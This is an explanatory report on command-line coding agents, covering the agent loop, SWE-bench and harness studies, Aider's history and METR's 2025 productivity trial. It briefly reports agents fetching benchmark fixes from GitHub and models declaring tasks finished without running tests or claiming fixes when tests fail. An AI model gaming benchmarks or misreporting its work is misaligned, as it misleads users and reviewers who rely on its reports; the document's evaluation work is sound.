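# Coding agents in daily use: what experienced users report about reliability and progress

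## How a command-line coding agent works and how its reliability is judged

A coding agent is a program that uses a large language model to change software. The model can only take in and produce text, so the agent acts on its output by opening files, editing them and running commands. It passes the results back to the model and repeats the cycle until the model produces a final answer. A command-line agent runs in a terminal, the window where programmers type commands, and works directly on the files in the user's project. Engineers use these agents to fix bugs, add features and, by 2026, rewrite whole programs. They disagree about how far to rely on the results, partly because the available kinds of evidence measure different things.

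Command-line coding agents are recent. Paul Gauthier released Aider, an open-source program that edits a project's files from a chat in the terminal, in 2023. Anthropic opened Claude Code to the public as a preview in February 2025, and OpenAI launched Codex CLI that April (Bolin, *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, 2026). In late 2026 the leading command-line agents are Claude Code, which runs Anthropic's Claude models, and Codex, which runs OpenAI's GPT-6 models. Between February and April 2026 METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, surveyed 349 technical workers, half of whom regularly used Claude Code. METR found some respondents through its staff's contacts, so the share among all programmers may differ.

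### One bug fix, step by step

*Coding agent fundamentals*, a set of UT Austin lecture slides from August 2026, includes a small bug that makes a command-line program crash when someone runs an empty search. The programmer opens a terminal in the project's repository, which holds the project's files and a record of every change to them, and starts the agent there. The programmer asks for an empty search to print no results and exit without an error, and for other searches to behave as before, but does not name the file at fault.

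The agent assembles a prompt, the text that goes to the model. Besides the user's request, the prompt contains standing instructions that the user does not normally see, descriptions of the available tools, and facts such as the current directory. Many projects also keep a file of rules, often named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which might give the command for running the tests. The model can respond with an answer for the user or with a tool request, which gives a tool's name and arguments in a fixed format. The surrounding software then picks the tool request out of the model's text, runs the tool and puts the result into the next prompt, as Willison describes in *How coding agents work*.

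Here the first tool request is to search the repository for "empty_query". The agent runs the search, adds the matching lines to the prompt and calls the model again. The next request might be to open one of the matching files. Good agent software checks each request before acting on it. Raschka's *Components of A Coding Agent* lists the usual checks: whether the tool exists, its arguments are valid, the file is inside the project, and the user has to approve the request.

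Once the relevant code is in the prompt, the model outputs an edit, and the agent writes it to disk. The resulting set of line changes is called a patch. The agent then runs the test suite, the project's automated checks that its code behaves as intended. In the UT Austin example, the agent first runs only the tests for empty searches, then displays the patch, runs two programs that look for common coding errors, and finally runs the full suite.

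If two tests fail, the agent adds their error messages to the next prompt, the model outputs a revised edit, and the agent runs the tests again. This cycle is called the agent loop, and each retry is another pass through it. The loop ends when the model outputs a message to the user without a tool request. That message is also model output, so it can contain a claim that the bug is fixed even when tests still fail or were never run.

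Each pass makes the prompt longer, because the model keeps no memory between calls and the agent has to resend the history. The prompt must fit in the context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. Providers measure the window in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model's own output uses up part of it. When a long task approaches the limit, Claude Code and Codex replace the history with a shorter version, a step called compaction. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the shorter version keeps the user's requests and key pieces of code but may drop detailed instructions from early in the conversation. The agent can therefore lose a rule it followed earlier, unless the user has put it in the project's instruction file.

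Once the tests pass, the programmer can tell the agent to commit the change, which records it in the repository's history. In a shared project, the patch then becomes a pull request, which is reviewed before anyone merges it. A maintainer, who helps decide which changes the project accepts, reads the patch and approves it, rejects it or asks for more work. In its slides, UT Austin advises reviewers to read the patch and the test output instead of the agent's closing message, and to decide before seeing any code what evidence they will require. It also warns against accepting a result because the plan for it looked good.

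### How an old bug becomes a benchmark task

SWE-bench, which Carlos Jimenez and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses tests from a project's history instead of a human reviewer to evaluate an agent's code. Its tasks come from twelve open-source Python projects on GitHub. Each task is based on a merged pull request that resolved a reported issue and changed the test suite. The agent receives the text of the issue and the repository as it stood just before the fix, but not the human fix or the tests that came with it.

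OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reproduces a task from SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics. A user had reported that the function kernS crashed on the expression (2*x)/(x-1) because the code used a variable before giving it a value. The hidden test calls kernS on the same expression and checks that the result equals 2*x/(x-1). It fails on the old code and passes after the human fix, so it is a "fail-to-pass" test. Each task also has "pass-to-pass" tests, which pass before and after the fix and catch damage to other parts of the program. The grader applies the agent's patch and runs both sets. A task counts as solved only if every test passes, and clumsy or hard-to-read code is not penalized. The pass rate is the share of tasks solved.

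Keeping the fix hidden from the agent takes some care because the fix is in a public repository. Agents could reach the web in early runs for *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026), and 71% of attempts with DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the original fix from GitHub. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off network access.

Most studies use SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks. OpenAI had 93 software developers screen 1,699 of the original tasks, with three people judging each, and removed 68% of them for vague descriptions, unfair tests or other defects. The remaining tasks are mostly small. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) reports that the screeners expected an experienced engineer to need less than an hour for about nine in ten of them, and more than four hours for only three tasks. Among the tasks rated quickest, the human fix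 changed five lines on average. Nearly half the tasks come from the web framework Django. A high score is thus good evidence about short, clearly described repairs to well-known Python code. However, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February 2026 because of flawed tests and leaked answers (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026).

### Model and harness

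In the bug fix above, the harness does everything except generate text, which is the model's job. The harness is the software around the model, including its instructions, tools, memory handling and settings. Claude Code is a harness, and Claude Opus 5.5 is a model. The same model can behave differently in different harnesses, because each gives it different text and handles its output differently.

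UT Austin's slides give an example from LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents. Its stock harness let the model write a solution, reread the code and stop. LangChain changed the instructions, added a description of the working environment and required a round of checks before the agent could finish. The same model's score on a benchmark of terminal tasks rose from 52.8 to 66.5. Requiring the agent to run its code instead of rereading it contributed most to the gain. These are a vendor's figures for its own product, but it is easy to see how the changes could help.

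Liu and Han looked for such effects with better controls. They ran seven models in Claude Code, the open-source product OpenCode, and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness whose only tool runs shell commands. The instructions and tool descriptions sent with every call came to 16,600 tokens in Claude Code, 7,000 in OpenCode and 800 in mini-SWE-agent. Responses from the open model Qwen3.8-27B sometimes hit a length cap. Claude Code then prompted the model to continue, but OpenCode did not. In OpenCode, 34 attempts ended at the cap, and 33 of them failed. With Qwen, OpenCode finished 8 to 9 percentage points behind the other two harnesses over 445 tasks. With another model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode was 14 points ahead of mini-SWE-agent on the 45 hardest tasks.

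Such cases were exceptions. Liu and Han also repeated runs without changing anything, a control that most comparisons lack. Repeating a run changed the outcome of a median of 13% of the 45 hardest tasks. Switching the harness also changed 13%, while switching the model changed 26%. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 36 to 38 of the 45 tasks in every harness. The other six models, none of them from OpenAI or Google, passed at most 27. For some models, cost varied more than success. An attempt with GLM-5.3-Flash cost three to four times as much in Claude Code as in OpenCode, whereas for Opus 5.5 the most expensive harness cost only 8% more than the cheapest.

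Other studies report bigger effects, partly because their conditions differed. In *Beyond the Model*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that a single model's scores on the public SWE-bench Verified leaderboard differed by 19.4 points between the best and worst harness, close to the 22.8 points that separated Claude models within one harness. But the advantage of a fuller harness shrank as models improved. OpenHands, an open-source harness, beat mini-SWE-agent by 13.6 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and by 5.5 with its successor, Claude 4 Sonnet. The effect also depended on the task. On ProgramBench, where agents must write an entire program from scratch, only the newest models gained consistently from a fuller harness, and Qwen3.7-Max scored 9.5 points higher in Claude Code than in mini-SWE-agent.

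Memory handling can also make a large difference when the context window is small. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) compared two versions of one harness using a model limited to 20,480 tokens of context. The version that shortened old tool results and reacted to stalled work solved 72 of 169 tasks, while the other solved 43. Context is usually much less limited in ordinary use. Hu and colleagues, for instance, let the history reach 350,000 tokens before compressing it. For short bug fixes with a strong model, the choice of harness probably matters less than the choice of model. The harness matters more with weaker models, small context windows and large open-ended jobs.

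### The kinds of evidence

An engineer's personal account can record failures that a pass rate leaves out. In *Why Are Coding Agents So Dumb?*, the software developer Lynch (2026) describes leaving an agent to work on a long task overnight. After two minutes, it stopped to ask what to name a branch (a separate line of changes in the repository) and waited until morning for the answer. SWE-bench has no user to answer questions, so it doesn't measure this kind of problem. However, an account like this covers only one person's projects and offers no controlled comparison. Lynch blames the harness and may be right, but the model generated the question, and only a trial that swapped one and kept the other could show which was responsible.

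Surveys can easily gather many users' impressions, including on matters that logs don't cover, such as whether the work was worth doing. But a self-reported speedup is only the user's estimate of how much faster AI makes the work, because it compares the time the work took with a guess at how long it would have taken without AI. Survey results also depend on who replies, and only about 2% of the people METR emailed for its 2026 survey responded.

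A randomized trial measures how AI affects the time tasks take, rather than relying on a guess. Researchers randomly decide whether a developer may use AI on each task and then compare the times, so that a difference doesn't merely reflect which tasks people preferred to give an agent. METR, which has run such trials, considers them carefully controlled but very expensive. Choosing the tasks is also difficult, because people with access to AI take on different work from people without it.

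Usage logs, the records that a tool's maker keeps of real sessions, cover far more people and more varied work than any trial. Unlike a trial, however, they don't control for which jobs users choose to give the agent. If users give agents only the jobs they expect to go well, a high success rate reflects the users' judgement as much as the agent's ability.

Benchmarks are the easiest evidence to repeat, and they let researchers compare two models on identical tasks. METR is mainly concerned that benchmarks cover a narrow range of work, favour tasks that are easy to grade, and may overstate what agents can do in practice. Small differences in score may also be due to chance, because the same agent can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. Liu and Han calculate that with 45 tasks, a test would detect a 13-point difference between two harnesses only about half the time. With 445 tasks,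 it would detect a difference of about 5 points four times in five.

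## Aider with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 2024 to early 2025

Before Claude Code and Codex, a popular way to edit code from the terminal was to run Aider with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model that Anthropic released in June 2024 and updated that October. Anthropic has since replaced the model several times, and agents that find files and run tests by themselves, such as Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode, have taken Aider's place. The reports from that period are still a useful baseline because users described which jobs they gave the tool, what they paid and where it failed.

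### Aider's design

The agent in the UT Austin example searched the repository for the faulty code. Aider left most of that work to the user, who typed /add and a file's name to put the file's full text into the prompt. For the rest of the project, Aider sent the model a map listing files, their most important classes and functions, and the lines that define them. Aider's *Building a better repository map with tree sitter* (2023) explains why with the example of making a class use the project's logging system instead of print statements. The model needs the whole class, but it only needs to know how to call the logging system.

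Aider builds the map with tree-sitter, a library that parses source code into its grammatical parts. It uses the result to find where the project defines each function and which other files use it. Aider then treats the files as a network, linked by their dependencies, and ranks them with a graph algorithm. It adds the most important definitions to the prompt until they fill a budget, about 1,000 tokens by default. If the map isn't enough, the model can respond with a request for more files.

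The model returns its changes in an edit format, a fixed layout that Aider can apply to files on disk. In the "whole" format, it outputs the complete new file. In the "diff" format, it outputs search/replace blocks, each giving a passage to find and its replacement. Diff saves time and tokens, but the model has to reproduce the old passage accurately or Aider can't find it. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 79.7% on Aider's tests with whole files and 75.2% with diff, but Aider (2024) still considered diff much more practical. Paul Gauthier, Aider's developer, also tried having models return code inside JSON, a common data format. Willison reports in *9 posts tagged "aider"* that Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average over five runs fell from 60.5% to 54.1% when it did this.

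After applying an edit, Aider commits it to the repository with a message the model wrote. The /undo command reverses that commit. Each request therefore leaves a separate step in the project's history, which the user can inspect or remove.

### One request from start to finish

In a 2024 blog post, Reilly Wood describes giving Aider one "commit-sized" piece of work at a time. One of Wood's projects had a Rust server and a web page with a table of library items. Wood wanted a change on the server to appear immediately on every open copy of the page.

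Wood first adds the relevant files to Aider, which for this job would be the server code and the page, index.html, and then briefly describes the change. Wood asked for a WebSocket, a connection that stays open so that the server can send updates, at the address /updates. The server was to send each changed item after a successful call to a function named update_handler, and the page was to pass the item to table.updateData(). Aider sends the request and the files to the model and turns the response into a commit. Wood skims the commit, then either keeps it, asks for a tweak, edits the code by hand or types /undo.

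Wood had already made most of the design decisions in this request, including the type of connection, its address, the event that triggers an update and the function that receives it. The model had to write the code that joined them. Other requests left more open, such as one for a "nice-looking" bookmark button that didn't have to do anything yet. Wood reports that Aider got most requests right on the first or second try, often in less than a minute, though this is an impression because Wood kept no count. A failed attempt took about a minute and could be removed with one command, so a request was worth trying even when success was uncertain.

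### What users found it could and could not do

Other users also had the most success with small, well-described changes. In *How I use LLMs*, a post from October 2024, another developer recommends Aider for narrow, well-defined tasks, such as making a website remember a visitor's colour theme. Some requests, such as filtering expired entries out of a function's results and writing a load test, took less than a minute. The developer turned off automatic commits to read each change first, because the models didn't fully follow a team's coding style. In *Aider*, Willison (2024) preferred the /ask command, which answers questions without changing any files. One question about the search code for Willison's blog cost two cents.

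Aider could break the code partway through building a larger feature. In the forum thread *Aider + claude 3.5 sonnet works really well with Elixir*, a user started a new project in Phoenix, a web framework for Elixir, and generated its login pages with a standard tool. The user then asked Aider to add a sign-up step in which each person creates a company or joins an existing one. Aider got stuck and left a half-finished file that didn't work. After a few more rounds the feature worked, and about an hour and a half of use had cost $0.95. Another participant found language models most helpful for short scripts, database queries and code skeletons. Some were unconvinced, including one who gave every new model the same test and got a wrong answer each time.

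The most detailed account of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on a large codebase comes from the software company DocSpring. Its developer used Cline, an agent that runs inside the VS Code editor, so the account is evidence about the model, not Aider. Claude wrote good documentation, unit tests and routine code. Setting up automatic package updates took six hours and about $50, and the developer thought doing it without the agent might have been quicker.

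Refactoring, which means reorganising code without changing what it does, went much worse. The developer asked Claude to gather the application's scattered permission rules into one set of classes. After a day's work, the first commits had created or changed 104 files and added 3,618 lines. Claude had called methods that didn't exist and invented user roles, and the developer had to check and fix every new class by hand. One test then crashed with an error that mentioned "find_all". Claude and two other models changed files almost at random, but none searched the code for that word or asked for a full error trace, which would have led to the cause, a missing line in the test. Claude also tended to write a test and declare the task finished without running the test.

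DocSpring's developer spent about $280 in five days, many times the hourly cost of the Phoenix project. The jobs were larger, and an agent resends its history on each pass, which adds to the bill. Wood avoided both the cost and the mess by keeping each request small enough to check at a glance, but had to find the right files and divide the work into steps.

### Confusion beyond 25,000 tokens

Long prompts caused problems even for users who could afford them. In January 2025 Gauthier wrote, in a remark Willison quoted, that every model seemed to get confused above about 25,000 to 30,000 tokens. Models stopped following their standing instructions and failed to find or copy code correctly. Gauthier had seen this with GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and DeepSeek, and thought it was perhaps the most common problem among Aider's users. The threshold was far below the 200,000 tokens that Claude 3.5 Sonnet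 could accept.

Gauthier gave no measurements with the remark, but users' accounts fit it. The October 2024 post recommends dropping unneeded files from the chat to save money and get more accurate answers. At DocSpring, Claude lost track of instructions when it had a lot of information to handle, and almost never updated its notes without a reminder. Aider was especially vulnerable to copying errors because its diff format requires exact copies of old code. The number is less certain, since it comes from one developer's experience and the effect probably varied with the model and the task.

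The figure is out of date for current models. Liu and Han report that Claude Code's instructions and tool descriptions alone fill more than half of Gauthier's limit, and Hu and colleagues let an agent's history grow to over ten times that limit. Neither study measured how accuracy changes with length, so long prompts may still reduce it somewhat.

### Aider's own benchmarks

Gauthier ran several benchmarks to choose settings and recommend models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet at first scored 55.1% on the one for refactoring. The model could output only about 4,000 tokens per response and often hit this limit partway through a long edit, so Aider began asking it to continue and joined the pieces. According to Aider's *Sonnet is the opposite of lazy*, the score rose to 64.0%, ahead of GPT-4o and behind only Claude 3 Opus. This is an early example of a harness change that made the same model more capable.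 Some of the long output was unnecessary, because Claude would often replace nearly a whole file to make a few small changes far apart in it. Aider also added instructions to keep edits short, so the gain may not have come only from getting around the output limit.

The main benchmark used exercises from Exercism, a website for learning to code. Its first version had 133 Python exercises, and by late 2024 it was too easy. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 112 of them, or 84.2%, and new records came from solving one or two more. Aider (2024) therefore built a harder version, called polyglot because it covers six programming languages. Seven models attempted all 697 Exercism exercises in those languages. All seven solved 258 of them, and 66 went unsolved. Aider kept the 225 that three or fewer models had solved.

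This selection probably exaggerated the gap between some models. The seven models included Claude 3.5 Sonnet but not OpenAI's o1, so the filter removed many exercises that Claude could do. The two had tied at 84.2% on Aider's *Code editing leaderboard*, the old Python version, but on the new benchmark o1 scored 61.7% and Claude 45.3%. The same version of Claude scored 51.6% when Aider tested it again in January 2025. Aider had changed between the tests and results vary between runs, so a six-point gap between two models might not have meant much.

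Each exercise allows two attempts. Epoch AI's *Aider Polyglot* says that if the first fails, the model receives the test errors and can revise its code. The headline score counts exercises solved on either attempt. *Aider Polyglot leaderboard results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet* (Willison, 2025) lists the top five entries in February 2025. The table below adds Claude 3.5 Sonnet to those five and includes first-attempt scores from Aider's full leaderboard.

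| Model | Solved on first attempt | Solved after second attempt | Cost of all 225 exercises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended reasoning | 29.3% | 64.9% | $36.83 |
| DeepSeek R1 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 27.1% | 64.0% | $13.29 |
| o1, high reasoning effort | 23.7% | 61.7% | $186.50 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended reasoning | 24.4% | 60.4% | $17.72 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 21.0% | 60.4% | $18.16 |
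| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22.2% | 51.6% | $14.41 |

In the second entry, DeepSeek R1 worked out a solution and Claude 3.5 Sonnet turned it into edits. The pair scored 12 points higher than Claude alone and cost slightly less. Most of the newer models' lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet came from the second attempt. On the first attempt, o3-mini solved slightly fewer exercises than Claude, but it finished almost 9 points ahead once it was given the test errors.

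Claude 3.5 Sonnet took 21 seconds per exercise on average, which is consistent with users' reports of changes in under a minute. Its 84% on the easier exercises is also close to Wood's impression that most small requests worked by the second try. Its polyglot score was much lower because Aider had chosen those exercises for being hard. Users could not predict from either percentage how often their own requests would succeed unless they knew which set of exercises their work resembled.

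The benchmark didn't capture the failures users complained about most. Its Exercism exercises are small and self-contained, so they didn't test work in a large codebase, and only one of the 225 filled Claude 3.5 Sonnet's context window. Aider also ran the tests and sent Claude the errors, which more than doubled its score, whereas DocSpring's developer had to keep reminding Claude to run tests. Price also mattered more in daily use than in the rankings. An exercise cost about 83 cents with o1 and 6 cents with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. DocSpring's developer thought o1-preview was slightly better than Claude but couldn't justify paying five times as much.

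### The argument about missing software

Some users claimed very large gains. In a testimonial in *AI Pair Programming in Your Terminal*, Aider's page on Python's package index, one user says the tool "easily quadrupled" their productivity. In early 2025, someone started a long online discussion among programmers by questioning such claims. They argued that AI coding tools had been available for about two years and some developers reported working five or ten times faster, yet nobody could point to the extra software. They added that applications did not seem to gain useful features any faster, and that even the AI companies, which presumably had many expert users, were slow to add basic features to their own chat products. They guessed that the real overall gain was 10 to 30%, and suspected that there might be no net gain.

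The most convincing reply was that the large speedups were real but applied to a small part of the job. One participant spent about a tenth of the working week on mock-ups of user interfaces and could now make them about five times faster, which would cut the total time for the same work by 8%. In practice the participant saved no time, because they made more detailed mock-ups and revised them more often. That is a benefit, but it doesn't produce additional products. Others estimated their overall gain at 5 or 10% because they spent most of their time working out requirements, reviewing code or understanding large systems.

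Another reply was that programmers depend on the rest of their organisation. If a task needs a day each from an analyst, a programmer and a tester, a programmer who becomes twice as fast soon has to wait for the other two. The gains may also have been concentrated in a few people. If 10 employees in a company of 1,000 become ten times as productive, total output rises by only about 9%, which an outsider would hardly notice. Much of what people made with AI, such as throwaway scripts and pages for inspecting data, was never meant for release.

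These replies explain how large individual gains could remain hidden, but they don't show that the gains existed. Several participants suspected that users noticed the time they saved but not the time they lost. Code that takes a minute to generate can cause a bug weeks later, and a colleague may have to fix it. No one in the discussion had timed the same kind of work with and without AI. METR did so in a trial that spring and found that experienced developers were slower with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

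Aider itself partly meets the demand for finished software, because it is a widely used program built largely from AI-generated code. Aider's *Release history* reports that the tool usually writes 70 to 80% of the new code in each release, based on the repository's commits, though the share was 21% in version 0.85.0 and 92% in version 0.82.0. These figures don't measure how long Gauthier spent on requests and corrections, or how quickly the program would have developed without AI.

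One participant's estimates also suggest how fast the tools were changing. The participant guessed that the speedup was about 1.2 times with the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 1.5 times with the October 2024 version and more than 2 times with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in Claude Code. Both the model and the harness changed between the last two estimates.

### Aider in 2026

Development of Aider has nearly stopped. The latest packaged version, 0.86.2, dates from 12 February 2026, according to the tool directory SkillBench. In November 2026 its description still recommended Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025. Gauthier's repository contains support for later models, including Claude 4.6 and GPT-5.4, but no packaged release includes it yet. Pinggy's *Best Open Source CLI Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) found no commits after 22 May. Some users have started their own version of the program, cecli,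 because they found Aider "painfully slow in receiving updates".

People still use Aider, though not many compared with the leading agents. Amplifying, which tracks coding agents' public output, estimates that Aider signed about 550 commits on GitHub in the week ending 25 October 2026. The estimate excludes private projects and users who turn the signature off. Aider has more than 49,000 GitHub stars, while Pinggy counted about 202,000 for OpenCode and 119,000 for Codex in August. Pinggy still rates Aider highly for small, careful edits with a clean commit history.

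The polyglot leaderboard is also no longer updated. In June 2026, Steel.dev's copy still listed GPT-5, from August 2025, in first place with 88.0%, and the full run cost $29.08. That score left 27 exercises unsolved, close to the 21 still unsolved when Gauthier retired the Python version for being too easy.

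## The 2025 trial in which experienced developers were slower with AI

Between February and June 2025, METR timed 16 experienced open-source developers as they completed 246 tasks on their own projects. For each task, METR randomly assigned whether they could use AI. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports that tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI. They had expected it to save time, and afterwards they still believed it had.

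The developers mostly worked in Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in agent, and ran Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, the models Aider's users were choosing at the time. Cursor's agent works in the same kind of loop as command-line agents.

### How METR ran the trial

The developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years and had each made about 1,500 commits to them. The projects included scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, and GHC, the main compiler for the language Haskell. On average, the projects were about ten years old and had 1.1 million lines of code. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

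Each developer listed bugs, features and other work that the project needed, and split large jobs into tasks of two hours or less where possible. For each task, they forecast how long it would take with and without AI. METR then ran a simulated coin flip to decide whether they could use AI on that task.

One task was to fix a function in stdlib, a JavaScript library for numerical computing. The function splits text into sentences, but it treated each exclamation mark in "HAPPY BIRTHDAY!!!" as a separate sentence. The developer predicted the fix would take an hour without AI and 45 minutes with it. The task was randomly assigned to be done without AI, and the fix took 24 minutes.

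Because the developers listed their tasks before the coin flip, AI couldn't change what counted as a task. Some earlier studies instead counted lines of code or pull requests, which can rise without more work getting done, for example when a model produces wordier code or a developer splits one change into three.

On tasks randomly assigned to allow AI, developers could use any AI tool they liked, or none. They used no AI in 16% of the AI-allowed tasks whose recordings METR analysed. On the other tasks, they could use search engines but no AI, including AI autocomplete. Developers chose the order of their tasks and sent each finished change to their project for review. They reported the time they spent before and after the review, and usually recorded their screens.

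### The forecast, the belief and the measurement

The table below applies each figure to a task that would take 60 minutes without AI. METR also asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts to predict the result from a description of the trial.

| | Change in time with AI | Length of a 60-minute task |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' prediction | 39% less | 37 minutes |
| Machine-learning experts' prediction | 38% less | 37 minutes |
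| Developers' forecast before the work | 24% less | 46 minutes |
| Developers' belief after the trial | 20% less | 48 minutes |
| Measured result | 19% more | 71 minutes |

METR (2026) gives a confidence interval of +2% to +39% for the measured slowdown, so the 60-minute task could take between 61 and 83 minutes with AI.

The 19% is not a simple comparison of averages. The AI-allowed tasks took 34% longer on average, but they also happened to be slightly harder. Developers had forecast an average of 116 minutes for them without AI, compared with 106 minutes for the other tasks. Becker and colleagues corrected for this with the equation

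log T = α + β·AI + δ·log F + ε

Here T is the time a task took, F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, and AI is 1 if the developer was allowed to use AI and 0 otherwise. ε covers everything else that made a task quicker or slower. The percentage change in time is exp(β) − 1, so a 19% increase corresponds to a β of about 0.17.

METR considers the gap between belief and measurement a more reliable finding than the slowdown. One end of the interval for the slowdown is close to zero, but the whole interval is far from what developers forecast and later believed (METR, 2025). Even at the low end, 61 minutes, the task would have taken 13 minutes longer than they thought. METR considered titling its main chart "Developers Overestimate Speedup", but put the slowdown in the title because it trusted the measurement and thought the weaker wording would understate a real result.

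The belief figure comes from a single exit-survey question, which asked developers how much AI had changed the time they spent across all their tasks. Some may have been relying on faint memories, because the exit interviews took place between a day and about six weeks after a developer's last task. But the forecasts, which developers made task by task, were wrong in the same direction.

Developers had some sense of where AI would help. They were not slower with it on tasks where they expected it to save at least a third of the time, and the slowdown was larger where they expected smaller savings. They also predicted fairly well which tasks would take longest. Users' accounts of which jobs suit an agent may therefore be more reliable than their estimates of the time saved.

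### Possible causes of the slowdown

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown. They found evidence that five contributed, though it was stronger for some than for others. They found evidence against six and could not settle the other ten. They caution that the trial was too small to test so many explanations separately.

The developers' optimism about AI may have contributed to the slowdown. The trial didn't require them to use AI, so anyone who noticed that it was slowing them down could have stopped. There is good evidence that they misjudged AI's effect on their speed, but it is an inference that this made them use it too much. Some may have knowingly accepted slower work because it was easier. After the trial, 69% of them kept using Cursor, which suggests that they valued something about it other than speed.

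Familiarity with the code is a somewhat better supported explanation. For tasks in the second half of the trial, developers rated how much experience they had with that kind of work and how much documentation they would need. AI slowed them down more on tasks they knew well and needed little documentation for. One developer had never used Git hooks, which are scripts that run automatically at points such as a commit, and estimated that AI had saved three hours on a task involving them. Becker and colleagues call this evidence moderate.

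The evidence on repository size comes mainly from developers' comments. One reported that the agent made odd changes in other parts of the code, which took time to find and remove. Another thought errors depended on the size of the file the agent was editing. The projects were also larger than those in earlier studies that found a speedup, but those studies differed in many other ways. The trial had no group of small projects for comparison, so it cannot show how much size mattered.

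Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and often spent time reading, testing or altering suggestions before rejecting them. One spent at least an hour on an attempt with the AI before reverting it and doing the work by hand. Three-quarters of the developers said they read every line of the code they accepted, and 56% said they often had to make major changes to it.

METR's screen recordings show where some of the extra time went. On AI-allowed tasks, developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and 4% waiting for it, or roughly six minutes and three minutes of a 71-minute task. They also spent time writing prompts. Compared with tasks without AI, they were idle for a somewhat larger share of the time and spent a smaller share writing code and looking things up. This data covers only 44 AI-allowed tasks, and METR labelled the shorter recordings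 first, so the figures may not represent the longest tasks.

The fifth factor is knowledge that nobody had written down. One developer knew that a line of code had to stay because of an unusual case involving older data, but found such knowledge hard to put into a prompt. Another compared the AI to a new contributor. This explanation seems likely for projects this old, but the only evidence for it is comments like these.

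One unsettled explanation for the slowdown is that developers did more work per task when they had AI. They produced 47% more lines of code per hour of forecast work, although a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. However, developers who said AI had led them to expand their tasks slowed down less than the others, when they should have slowed down more if this explanation were right.

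### What participants said about it

Domenic Denicola maintains jsdom, a project that reproduces much of a web browser in JavaScript and is popular for automated testing. On weekends over about five weeks, Denicola did 19 tasks for the trial, nine of them with AI. With AI available, an investigation into slow tests took more than four hours instead of the expected 30 minutes, and a large batch of new tests, forecast to take one hour, took even longer than the investigation.

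Denicola wondered whether the coin flips had been unlucky. But forecasts for tasks without AI were also wrong in both directions. One bug fix took 6 minutes instead of 20, and an infrastructure task took 90 minutes instead of 60. Denicola concluded that the combined result deserved more trust than guesses about how individual tasks might have gone.

Writing the tests should have suited a model, because jsdom already had many similar tests to copy. The models still left out links to the bug reports, repeated the test's name unnecessarily and made up new cases instead of reproducing the one a user had reported. After Denicola refined the prompt, the agent produced three or four good tests in a row, then went wrong again. Starting a new session with the same prompt fixed the problem but took time.

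Denicola was also surprised by how badly the models turned web standards into code, since the standards are written almost like programs. The models often relied on outdated patterns from their training instead of the text of the standard. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, kept using a constant that is not in the standard for CSS, the language for styling web pages. Denicola found that directing the agent made repetitive work more fun, but did not think it made the work faster.

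A developer of the codebase behind the discussion site LessWrong reported often losing time by opening social media while a prompt was running and staying there long after the model had finished. This happened less during the trial than in ordinary work. Cursor had a setting that rang a bell when a response was ready, but the developer discovered it only after the trial. The developer also kept correcting the same small breaches of the project's coding conventions, which standing instructions could have prevented.

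The LessWrong developer also left some work out of the study, including important or daunting tasks they didn't want to risk having to do without AI, and large new features that were hard to describe in advance. AI might have helped most with that work, so leaving it out could have made the tools look worse. METR's estimate for this developer alone ranged from a 200% slowdown to a 40% speedup, which is too wide to show whether AI made them slower or faster.

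Philipp Burckhardt, one of two stdlib developers in the trial, estimated at the end that AI had made the work 20 to 30% faster. In Burckhardt's *Using AI in the development of stdlib*, the clearest successes involved details that are easy to forget, such as the syntax of a rarely used command-line tool. The agent also wrote one code-checking rule almost entirely on the first attempt. It got stuck on another, and Burckhardt kept asking for fixes when it would have been better to start again or write the rule by hand. Burckhardt suggests that people remember when AI produces a tool in seconds but forget the many short delays caused by checking and correcting code. The trial did not test this explanation, but it is consistent with developers believing they were faster when they were measured as slower.

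METR estimates that AI sped up a quarter of the developers, though each developer's estimate rests on only about 15 tasks on average. One of them, Quentin Anthony, took 38% less time with AI. According to The Decoder's *AI coding can make developers slower even if they feel faster* (2025), Anthony recommends starting new chats often, choosing models for their particular strengths and setting a firm limit on time spent with them. A time limit might have saved Burckhardt some time on the second code-checking rule.

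### Did they need more practice with Cursor?

Although 93% of the developers had used language models before, only 44% had used Cursor. Critics argued that working with an agent inside an editor is a separate skill from chatting with a model, and that METR had mostly measured developers who were still learning it.

METR's checks give this objection little support. Developers who already knew Cursor slowed down about as much as those who didn't. Excluding up to the first eight AI-allowed tasks from each developer made no meaningful difference, and developers showed no clear improvement over their first 50 hours of use. Burckhardt and Denicola, who had little previous experience with agents, both doubted that inexperience with Cursor was a major cause of the slowdown.

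The best evidence for the objection was one developer with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience, whose tasks seemed to go about 25% faster with AI. After the paper appeared, a second developer, who had been slower with AI, told METR that they had misreported their experience and had used Cursor for over 100 hours before the trial. Counting both as experienced changes the estimate from a 25% speedup to roughly zero, as Becker and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote.

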